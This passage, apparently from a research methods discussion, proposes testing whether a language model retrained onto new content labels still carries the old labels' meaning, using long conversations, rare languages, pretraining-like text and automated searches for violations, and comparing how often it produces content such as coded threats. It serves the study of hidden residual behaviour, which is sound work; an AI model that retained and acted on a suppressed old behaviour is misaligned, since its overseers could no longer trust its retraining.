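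The researchers should also make this comparison on unusual prompts, which could include very long conversations, less common languages, text that resembles the original pretraining documents, and prompts from an automated search for violations. All models may do worse on such prompts, so a higher violation rate alone wouldn't show that the old meaning had returned. It would be stronger evidence if the retargeted model produced texts that the old level 1 allowed, such as coded threats, more often than the model that never learned the old labels.
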